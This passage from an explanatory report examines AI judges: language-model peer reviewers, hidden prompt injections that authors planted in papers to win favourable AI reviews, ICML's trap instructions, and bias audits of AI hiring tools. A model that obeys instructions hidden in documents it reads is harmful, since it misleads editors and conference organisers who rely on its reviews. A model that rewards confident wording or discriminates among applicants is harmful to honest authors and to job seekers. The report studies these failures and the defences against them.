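For overall quality, the rank correlation was 0.43 between two experts and 0.52 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average. An average is easier to match than one person's rating. After correcting for this, the researchers put GPT-5 Pro's correlation with a single expert at 0.44, about the same as another expert's. With so few papers, the margin of error is wide, and the true correlation between experts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.66.

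GPT-5 Pro looks worse on ordinary correlation, which uses the ratings themselves instead of their order. Two experts' ratings correlated at 0.57, while GPT-5 Pro's ratings correlated with the experts' average at only 0.34, even without the correction. This measure gives more weight to papers with very high or very low ratings. GPT-5 Pro differed most from the experts on those papers because of the same score compression that the OpRaise team found in essay marks.

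Agreement also varied by criterion. On methods, GPT-5 Pro's ratings correlated with the experts' average at 0.54, compared with 0.36 between two experts. On claims and evidence, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.40. The experts did not agree with one another on open science, which includes whether authors share their data (−0.03), so there was little agreement for the model to match. GPT-5 Pro rated papers 17 points lower than the experts on open science and 6 points higher on overall quality. The Unjournal publishes its evaluations, and the researchers could not rule out that GPT-5 Pro had seen some discussion of the papers during training.

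Results at machine-learning conferences are more mixed. Teo and colleagues' system had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.57 on papers submitted to ICLR, 0.39 at NeurIPS and 0.33 at ICML. Some of the systems in the comparison give no scores, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 infer a score from the text of each review. The correlation may be higher at ICLR because it publishes the reviews of every rejected paper. The other two publish them only if the authors agree, which seldom happens with very weak papers, and without those the rest are harder to rank. One older system, which reads only the beginning of a long paper, had a correlation of about zero at ICLR.

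A model that ranks papers sensibly may still give scores that a conference can't use directly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared three models with people on ICLR 2026 papers. The human scores averaged 4.3 out of 10, while GPT-5 averaged 6.8 and the Llama and Qwen models both averaged 7.9. The human scores were also about twice as spread out as the models'. A conference that applied its usual acceptance threshold to the Llama scores would accept far too many papers.

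Adding AI reviewers helps less than adding people. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 conference submissions. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 people would. Together, the eight reviews still missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to people's.

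Wei and colleagues also had nine models act as chairs and decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. The comparison favours the human reviews because the conference had based its decisions on them, so an AI chair that reads them should reach the same decision more often, whichever reviews are better.

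### The same paper reviewed ten times

A University of Auckland team led by Zongrui Yang had several AI models each review 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for just over 30%. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of the papers.

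Giving a paper the same score in all ten runs is a demanding test. Voss treats the 56.5% pass rate as a failure of the most basic requirement for a reviewer, but a model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time, independently on each run, would pass for only about 57% of papers. People are hard to test this way, since they can't forget a paper and review it afresh.

Other models vary more. *Style over Substance* (2026), which mainly studied the effect of a paper's wording, also had each model review ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of the scores for a single paper was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With that much variation, a paper near the threshold could be accepted or rejected by chance. AAAI's reviews cost under a dollar each, so a conference could afford to average ten scores per paper and remove most of this noise.

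Changing the model can also change the verdict. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) traced how scores drifted between model versions and warns against treating them as stable measurements of a paper's quality. It calls for conferences to control which version they use and to validate their thresholds. It also found that recent models could identify who wrote already decided papers from the titles alone. Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers so that reputation does not affect the verdict, but this may not be enough when an AI reviews a resubmitted paper.

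### Reviews that beat paid experts

The most favourable evidence for AI reviews concerns their advice rather than their scores. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service that pays experts well to comment on a paper before its authors submit it to a journal. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

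King and Worthington used all 124 eligible papers and their 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper under two conditions. In one, it received the anonymised paper and the instructions given to the human experts. In the other, it had instructions written for an AI and could search the web. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then compared each AI review with the human one. It judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

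The AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect of the review. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. In the main comparison, King and Worthington gave GPT-5.5 only the two reviews, so it might have ranked a review higher for criticism that sounded right but did not apply to the paper. When they also gave it the full paper, it ranked the AI review higher in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.

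An AI judge may also prefer AI writing, so human judgements are a useful check. Three former editors of leading journals each compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing which review was the AI's. They chose the AI review in 26 of the 30 comparisons, according to a Chinese news report, Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026). Three editors is a small sample, but their verdict is close to GPT-5.5's and is hard to explain as an AI's preference for AI writing. King directs the institute that developed rapidPeer, but the finding doesn't obviously promote the service, because it is that an AI writes better reviews than the service's paid experts.

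Length may confound any test of which review people prefer. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. AI reviews are often much longer than human ones. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, GPT-5's reviews of ICLR papers averaged about 3,400 words, compared with 450 for human reviews. However, length can't explain why the Harvard study found fewer incorrect claims in the AI reviews.

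Earlier comparisons were less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at the journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who didn't know who had written each review rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In a Carnegie Mellon University study, scientists assessed every point in a set of reviews. By that measure, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the highest-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. Claude Opus 4.8's better result may be partly because it is a newer model, but the studies also used different papers, reviewers and ways of judging.

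King and Worthington did not measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice produced better papers. In 38 sessions with Teo and colleagues' system, users agreed with 92% of the strengths it listed for their papers but only 68% of the weaknesses, and those who found it harsher tended to find it less helpful. Authors may resent correct criticism, so their satisfaction is a doubtful measure of a reviewer.

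The rapidPeer experts had instructions to help the authors, not to judge whether a paper suited a particular journal, so the study provides little evidence on whether an AI should decide what gets published. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) accepts the study as a limited demonstration that AI can help improve papers, but wants an accountable editor, with human reviewers the editor trusts, to make the decision.

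### When reviewers use language models themselves

Many reviewers already use AI, whether or not a conference provides an official AI review. ICML, a machine-learning conference that received 24,661 papers in 2026, tested how its rules affected this use. The stricter of its two policies banned any use of language models in reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review.

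Authors could insist on the ban. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors did not, Kim and colleagues randomly chose 10% to have only reviewers who were subject to the ban. These papers had an average score of 3.31 out of 6 and an acceptance rate of 27.0%, compared with 3.32 and 26.5% for the others. Reviews under the more permissive policy were about 7% longer. In a second comparison, they randomly assigned willing reviewers to one policy or the other and found no difference in scores on papers that had reviewers from both groups.

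Many reviewers broke the rules that the experiment tested. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a way it prohibited. The organisers hid instructions in the papers to detect breaches, but this method could catch only some of them. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews covered by the ban.

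How much the result shows about AI's influence depends on how much more the reviewers under the permissive policy used AI than those under the ban. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% of reviewers said they used a language model, four times the share under the ban. If those reports are accurate, using one had very little effect on scores. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, found a smaller difference. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, it classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. If the policies changed the behaviour of only 13 reviewers in 100, AI could have moved those reviewers' scores by about half a point without the experiment detecting it. However, Pangram makes mistakes and may miss reviewers who used AI only to understand the paper.

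AI-written text also makes it harder to test an AI reviewer against recent conference reviews. Voss cites an estimate that AI generated about 21% of the 76,139 reviews at ICLR 2026. A model's agreement with those reviews may partly be agreement with other models, and the measured agreement between "human" reviewers may be too high for the same reason. Researchers can avoid this by using older reviews, but those reviews and the decisions on the papers may be in a newer model's training data. King and Worthington's collection is less affected by AI-written reviews because many of its reviews predate ChatGPT.

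## Attempts to influence AI reviewers

Many reviewers give papers to a language model, even where a conference forbids it, so authors have a reason to influence the model. Some have put hidden instructions in their papers to tell an AI reviewer what to conclude. A paper's wording alone can also change an AI reviewer's score, sometimes without the author intending it.

### From seventeen preprints to a retraction

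In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported instructions to AI reviewers hidden in 17 preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for similar wording and found it in 18 preprints, all on arXiv, a server that computer scientists use heavily. Lin found none on four other preprint servers and none in published papers, but considers 18 a minimum because the public rarely sees the version of a paper that reviewers read.

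One co-author, an associate professor at KAIST in South Korea, called the instructions inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Command Manipulation Exposed in Papers from Washington, Columbia, KAIST*. Other authors defended the instructions as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because the instructions in these papers all asked for favourable treatment, whereas a real trap would only reveal that a reviewer had used AI.

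In 2026, ICML's organisers set the kind of trap Lin has in mind, hiding text in submissions to catch reviewers who broke the conference's ban on AI. The text was a harmless instruction, and a model that followed it left a recognisable mark in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. After a person had checked each case, ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers, who were reviewing as a condition of submission.

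By November 2026, hidden instructions had turned up in a journal article. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reports that Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to them on LinkedIn. The article, by five authors at Northeast Forestry University in China, had appeared the month before in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, investigated and retracted it for breaching editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Neither the lead author nor the university answered requests for comment. *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026), citing Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions, reports that the authors had admitted to the publisher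 that they added the text to a revised version of the manuscript.

The retraction does not show that the text affected the decision to publish, which could have happened only if a reviewer or editor gave the file to a language model. Arsel blamed reviewers who don't read their assigned papers, publishers who automate steps such as the final copyediting, and authors who try to game the system.

Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University, found another case in a preprint. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that the version a journal later published does not contain the instruction. This supports Lin's suspicion that searches of published papers miss some attempts.

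### Why a model can mistake a paper for an instruction

A language model receives the reviewer's instructions and the paper as one long sequence. It has learned to follow instructions, and a sentence in the paper can look much like one from the reviewer. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give priority to the user, but because the model has only learned this distinction, it may still follow an instruction in the paper. Ordinary software has less trouble because it treats a document as data and takes its commands from elsewhere. A human reviewer who found an instruction in the paper would know that the author wrote it, and would probably think less of the paper.

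A model may also read text in a file that is invisible to someone viewing the page. Techdirt's *prompt injection* quotes Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, warning about this risk in courts that use AI to summarise legal briefs. A year later, in August 2026, the site reported that someone suing without a lawyer had put hidden instructions in court filings. When lawyers tested several models, some quickly flagged the hidden text, but others did not.

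An AI reviewer can appear resistant to manipulation because it barely distinguishes good papers from bad ones. Teo and colleagues tested several review systems on 50 rejected papers that they had altered to influence an AI reviewer. The scores one system gave hardly changed, but it gave most papers a score between 4 and 6 anyway.

### Covert instructions, rewording and honest editing

Conferences forbid hidden instructions. In July 2025, ICML called them scientific misconduct even though its reviewers were not allowed to use AI. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), ICML compared them to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to accept one. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference can reject all of an author's submissions for a single attempt, whether or not the co-authors knew. ICLR also classes hidden instructions as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*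 (2026). Lin prefers the milder term "questionable research practice", because several papers contained almost identical wording, which suggests that some authors copied it from one another without much thought.

Honest editing makes a paper easier to understand, and the author checks every change. Both conferences let authors use a language model for such editing. ICLR requires them to disclose that they used one and holds them responsible for the result.

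Rewording that raises a paper's score without changing its content is harder to classify. The words are visible to everyone and may break no rule, but the research is no better. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) found that automated rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

Baumann and colleagues argue that most of that increase was undeserved because the changes were largely stylistic, though some of it may have been deserved, since clearer writing makes a paper better. Blind human ratings of both versions would be stronger evidence. Some changes also added interpretations that the results did not support, and an author who submitted such a paper unchecked would be responsible for false claims. But an editor who sees only the final text often can't tell careful editing from rewording aimed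 at an AI reviewer, so a ban on such rewording would be hard to enforce.

### Confident and cautious versions of the same paper

*Style over Substance*, from October 2026, tested how much wording affects AI reviewers' scores by giving them different versions of the same papers. The researchers used 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of 21 research areas. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident style and in a cautious style, with instructions to leave the claims, evidence, structure and length unchanged. Six AI reviewers then read one version at a time and scored it from 1 to 10. All six had been trained before 2026, so they could not have learned which papers ICLR had accepted.

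The researchers counted a score above 4.5 as an acceptance. The table gives the percentage of papers for which each result occurred:

| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only cautious version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
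| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six scored the confident versions higher on average, by between about 0.1 points (GPT-5.5) and 0.8 points (GLM 4.7). Some of the changed decisions were due to random variation in scores between runs. This variation should favour each version equally often, so the difference between the last two columns is a better measure of the bias. It is 18 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose scores vary most. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL rarely changed a decision because they gave nearly every paper a score far above the threshold.

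An author who edits an ordinary paper to sound more confident would probably gain less than these figures suggest, because most of the effect seems to be a penalty for caution. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. The cautious versions were also much further from normal academic writing, with 13.6 qualifying expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions.

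That penalty might be partly reasonable, because a reviewer could read "may work" as a weaker claim than "works". An automated check of factual consistency with the original gave the cautious versions 0.895 out of 1 and the confident ones 0.965, so the cautious wording may have changed the meaning slightly. But the experiments and results were the same, and a reviewer is supposed to judge whether they support the claims. The AI reviewers were also more positive about the methods and theory in the confident versions, although neither had changed.

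The researchers also made versions with features typical of native or non-native English writing, all of them grammatical. None of the six models showed a statistically significant preference. To check that the differences were large enough to detect, they told three models to give substantial weight to style, and all three then clearly favoured the native versions. This is reassuring for authors who write well in a second language, but the test did not cover papers with grammatical mistakes.

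Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident wording, but it also agreed most with human reviewers. It scored 0.882 on the study's measure of alignment with human scores, higher than the 0.835 that human reviewers reached with each other. A conference that chose its AI reviewer only by its agreement with people would have picked the model that confident wording influenced most.

### Whether authors should write for the machine

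Human reviewers also respond to style. *Style over Substance* cites preliminary experimental evidence that abstracts with the same scientific content tend to get lower ratings when the English seems non-native. The medical journal *Stroke* accepted a smaller share of papers from countries where English is not the main language, even after researchers adjusted for other differences. Reviewers also often disagree about which papers are good. Baumann and colleagues cite experiments at the NeurIPS conference which suggest that different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

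Baumann and colleagues reply that human reviewers make different errors, which partly cancel out, while AI reviewers tend to make the same ones. In their tests, the AI reviewers' scores correlated with one another at 0.49 but with human scores at 0.15. Wording that raises one model's scores may work on thousands of papers and on other models too, whereas learning to please one human reviewer helps an author little with the next.

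This is a good argument against letting one model decide which papers to accept. It is weaker against an AI review that an editor reads alongside several human ones. Human biases don't all cancel out either. If most reviewers dislike non-native English, adding more reviewers won't remove that bias. AI reviewers may be fairer than people on that point, and they are easier to test with altered papers.

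Authors already write for their reviewers, and most of what helps a human reviewer, such as a clear statement of the method, also helps a model. Writing for a model becomes a problem when an honest author has reason to be cautious. A researcher with a small sample ought to say that the result is uncertain, and should not get an unfairly low score for doing so. If AI scores affected acceptance, authors near the threshold would feel pressure to sound more certain than they are, and readers would find it harder to judge how far to trust the results. The rewritten papers in Baumann and colleagues' study also became more alike, which could put unconventional writing at a disadvantage.

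Writing for an AI reviewer may not work when people also read the paper. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites research in which AI reviewers gave higher ratings to AI-written papers than to human-written ones. In real peer review, however, people gave weak papers lower ratings when a detector found AI-written text in them. The AI text may not have caused this, as careless authors may both use more of it and do worse research. Still, an author can't safely assume that a change that raises an AI reviewer's rating will also raise people's ratings. It is more reasonable to expect the conference to fix or replace an AI reviewer that penalises honest caution than to expect every author to adapt to it.

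### Defences and their costs

Conferences and journals can clean a paper of hidden instructions before an AI reviewer reads it. Lin recommends comparing the text stored in the file with the text visible on the page and investigating any differences. This takes little effort, but formulas and unusual formatting could cause false alarms. Software that searches for suspicious wording would also flag legitimate research on the subject, including Lin's own article, which quotes the instructions it discusses. Someone therefore has to check the results. Cleaning also protects only the cleaned copy, not one a reviewer obtained elsewhere, and it leaves visible wording in place.

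Tomorrow's Publisher describes an experiment in *JAMA Network Open* on simulated medical reviews, in which stricter instructions did not consistently protect three AI systems from hidden text. If models became better at resisting hidden text, ICML's trap for reviewers would work less well, because it depends on models following such text. Most of the models that ICML tested before its 2026 deadline followed the hidden text more than 80% of the time.

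A conference can detect a bias towards certain wording by testing its AI reviewer on papers rewritten without changing their content, as *Style over Substance* recommends. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to test for manipulation before they use any AI reviewer. The tests need a large set of papers, checks that the rewrites mean the same thing as the originals, and repeated reviews to separate bias from chance. A conference would have to rerun them whenever it changed the model, and they can find only the biases that someone thought to test for.

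People can read a share of the submissions without AI, much as teachers make a tenth of the comparisons in No More Marking's system. A random sample helps estimate how common manipulation is, but it misses most individual cases. If 50 of a conference's submissions contained hidden instructions, a sample of one in ten would include about five. The readers might not notice the instructions, but they could notice that a weak paper had an excellent AI score.

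When every paper has both human and AI scores, a conference can investigate the papers whose scores differ most. This could catch an instruction that turned a rejection into an enthusiastic acceptance. It would seldom catch rewording, because AI and human scores often differ anyway. Suppose both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and correlate at 0.15. The gap between them will have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so an extra 0.45 points from rewording would be hard to notice. The check also fails if the human reviewer secretly used AI, since the same text may have influenced both scores. Kim and colleagues found that secret use was common at ICML.

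A conference can also reduce authors' incentive to manipulate AI reviews by leaving scores and recommendations out of them, as AAAI did. A manipulated review can then influence a decision only by persuading a person. The drawback is that people still have to evaluate every paper.

Penalties matter most where detection is unreliable, because an author who expects to escape notice may still not want to risk every paper under review, as ICML's rule makes them do. The conference may also give the names of offenders to other conferences and journals that ask. The rule is hard on co-authors, who can lose unrelated papers because of something a colleague did without telling them, but it gives everyone on a paper a reason to check the final file. Lin argues that vague prohibitions will not deter determined authors and that institutions need to define and enforce clear penalties, for reviewers who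 misuse AI as well as for authors. Rules are spreading beyond individual conferences. In September 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted South Korean guidelines that ban hidden instructions.

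## Screening job applicants and auditing for bias

Employers often have only their own past hiring decisions to check an AI judge of job applications against. If those decisions were unfair to some groups of applicants, a judge that closely agrees with them is likely to be unfair too. Employers therefore also need to audit the judge for bias by examining how it treats different groups.

### How AI judges rank applicants

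Many systems compare a CV with a job posting and score the match. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes three features that the software company Workday offers employers. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. An employer can also give a general-purpose language model the posting and the CV and ask it for a score or a yes-or-no answer. *Examining personality assessment in asynchronous video interviews (AVI)* (2025) explains that in recorded video interviews, applicants answer set questions on camera, and AI, human raters or both score the answers.

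*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company pymetrics assessed job applicants with 16 online games instead of CVs. The games measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from people chosen at random from its database. An applicant who played like the employees got a high score, and the model recommended everyone who scored above 0.5 out of 1. The average position attracted 2,404 applications. The models recommended against 42% of applications, and recruiters were unlikely to look at those.

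Such a model learns who resembles the current staff, not who would do the job well. If a firm has hired mostly men, and men tend to play some of the games differently, the model may favour men without knowing anyone's sex. Past shortlisting decisions are no safer as a reference. In field experiments, researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in a signal such as the applicant's name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 140 such studies in 30 countries that found widespread ethnic discrimination. In an American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. An AI judge that reproduced those employers' decisions would reproduce the discrimination.

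### Work simulations and later careers

An employer can avoid relying on past hiring decisions by asking experts to score applicants' work on a realistic task. At an assessment centre, psychologists rate applicants for management jobs as they respond to simulated business problems. In *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection*, Bronkhorst and Becker (2026) trained a model to score the written responses.

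*Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a model that identifies leadership competencies in job applicants' responses to scenarios. Its developers collected 33 million words from 15,411 people who had applied for leadership jobs at 283 companies and had each responded to about 20 scenarios. Software sorted words and ideas that tended to occur together into 38 themes, which psychologists interpreted as competencies, such as strategic thinking or understanding emotions. Experts then labelled examples of each competency to train the model to recognise it. The model found 91% of the relevant signals in the text, and 92% of the signals it reported were correct.

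Bronkhorst and Becker tested the model on three new groups of leaders and applicants. In the first, with 1,168 applicants from 52 organisations, its scores correlated at 0.63 with those of three assessors who each had more than 30 years' experience. Correlations across the three groups ranged from 0.63 to 0.73. The model also spread its scores more widely than the assessors did, whereas most of the essay studies found score compression. The difference may come from training on labelled examples, which also reduced compression in the clock-drawing test.

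The model's scores correlated with career outcomes at 0.51 to 0.54. This is stronger evidence of validity than agreement with assessors, because an assessor's opinion of the responses doesn't determine someone's later career. However, one of the groups contained only 80 leaders from a single manufacturer, so a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.65. Managers' biases can also affect who gets promoted, and therefore the career outcomes used to check the model. Bronkhorst works for Evalex Talent Solutions, an assessment firm, and independent researchers have yet to repeat the study.

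### Matched tests and impact ratios

In a matched test, an auditor gives the judge two versions of the same application that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. If the verdicts differ on average across many pairs, the signal must be the cause. The auditor needs many names because any one name may also suggest an age or social class. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and gives the male and female applicants in each racial group the same surnames. A matched test can't detect a penalty for something that is more common in one group, such as a career break, because both versions describe the same career.

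An impact ratio compares the rates at which a judge selects real applicants:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a judge selects 60 of 200 applicants in group A and 36 of 200 in group B. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, a ratio of 0.6. American regulators' four-fifths rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues also require the difference to be statistically significant, with a z-score of at least 1.96, and here it is 2.8. If the judge had selected 6 of 20 and 4 of 20, the ratio would still be low, at 0.67, but the z-score would be only 0.7, and chance could easily explain the difference. Even a significant result doesn't prove discrimination, since the two groups may differ in qualifications that the job requires.

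Agreement with recruiters and an impact ratio measure different things, as three imaginary judges of the same 400 applicants show:

| Recruiters select from A and B | Judge selects | Kappa with recruiters | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 36 | The same people | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 60 and 60 | The same people, except for 20 in B | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 60 and 60 | 60 from each group by lottery | About 0 | 1.00 |

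The first judge copies the recruiters' decisions perfectly, including any bias. The second judge is checked against balanced decisions and agrees with the recruiters on 95% of the applicants, but all 20 of its mistakes are rejections of people in group B, which an overall agreement figure doesn't show. The lottery passes the audit. It would also pass a matched test, because names don't affect it, but it would be useless for finding good employees.

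A matched test that compares only two groups, such as men and women, can also miss effects that are the same for both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested the same CVs with male names, female names and no names. Adding a name of either gender lowered one model's score for an underqualified CV and raised another model's score for a well-qualified CV.

### What matched tests of language models have found

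In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models the same kind of test economists had given employers. They wrote 24,024 pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the applicant should get a telephone interview.

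Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5 accepted just the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and just the Black-named applicant in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. A second test compared men with women. The table gives the results of both tests for five models:

| Model | White minus Black, in points | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|
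| GPT-3.5 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 was the only model that favoured white names or men. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin, and the other four had no clear gap. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names most, by 3.01 points, and Claude 3 Haiku favoured women most, by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias that models learn from human text and then moved the models towards neutrality. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5 was the only 2023 model tested, so the evidence for a reversal between generations depends on a single model.

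Keita and colleagues found a bias towards men in newer models as well. They took 2,484 anonymised CVs and made 12 versions of each, for men and women in six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, then estimated a salary for every version. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. GPT-4o-mini, acting as an ordinary recruiter, estimated $899 more for men on average. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

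The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. A model could select more women for interviews and still predict that they will earn less, as many real employers might. But the versions that Keita and colleagues used differed in more than the name. They described men with phrases such as "technical lead" and women with phrases such as "people manager", because people often describe men and women that way. A reader could reasonably take those phrases as information about the person's work.

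Keita and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on 300 of the CVs, varying the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. When the wording was the same, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of the four acting as a senior expert. Male-associated wording raised it in all eight combinations of model and role. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap.

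Other studies add to the disagreement. Keita and colleagues cite one in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. In another, three models that match CVs to jobs favoured female names in only 11.1% of cases. A third, by Karvonen and Marks, found that models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points once the instructions included realistic details about the employer. Simple instructions to avoid bias had worked without those details but failed when they were added. An employer can't infer much about its own system from a published test of the same model, because the task and the instructions can change the size and direction of the bias.

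### An audit of four million applications

Impact ratios can also depend on how an auditor groups the data. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the scores that pymetrics gave to 4.2 million real applications for 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Every group passed the four-fifths rule, including Black applicants, whose ratio was 0.90. In an earlier analysis, pymetrics had reached the same conclusion.

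The result changed when the researchers calculated a ratio for each position, as American guidelines define the test. After a correction for testing many positions at once, the models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as each position's most selected group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

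Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains the difference with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 80 Black applicants for the warehouse and 20 for finance, and 50 white applicants for each. Overall, it recommends 50% of each group, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 1, but in finance that ratio is 0.4.

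The applicants played games, and the models did not use their race. The company also tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Hiding group membership from a judge, or adjusting the judge during training, is therefore no substitute for checking its decisions afterwards. The extent of the problem is uncertain because only 40% of applicants stated their race, and the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did. They also did not test whether applicants with high scores did better at work. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

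When many employers use the same vendor, one judge's mistakes can hurt an applicant's chances at several of them. The company kept each person's game results for 330 days and used them for any further applications. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any, as were 4% of those who applied for ten. Both figures are higher than they would be if each decision were independent. In a simulation, people had to apply for 25 positions to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

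Bommasani and colleagues blame reliance on a single vendor, and point out that they found no such pattern in the 83,000-application field experiment. But that experiment used fictitious applicants designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so several independent employers might all reject the same weak one. The comparison can't separate the effect of ability from the effect of sharing a vendor, except in the rare cases where two employers used exactly the same model, so that an applicant rejected by one was certain to be rejected by the other.

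### Applications written by AI

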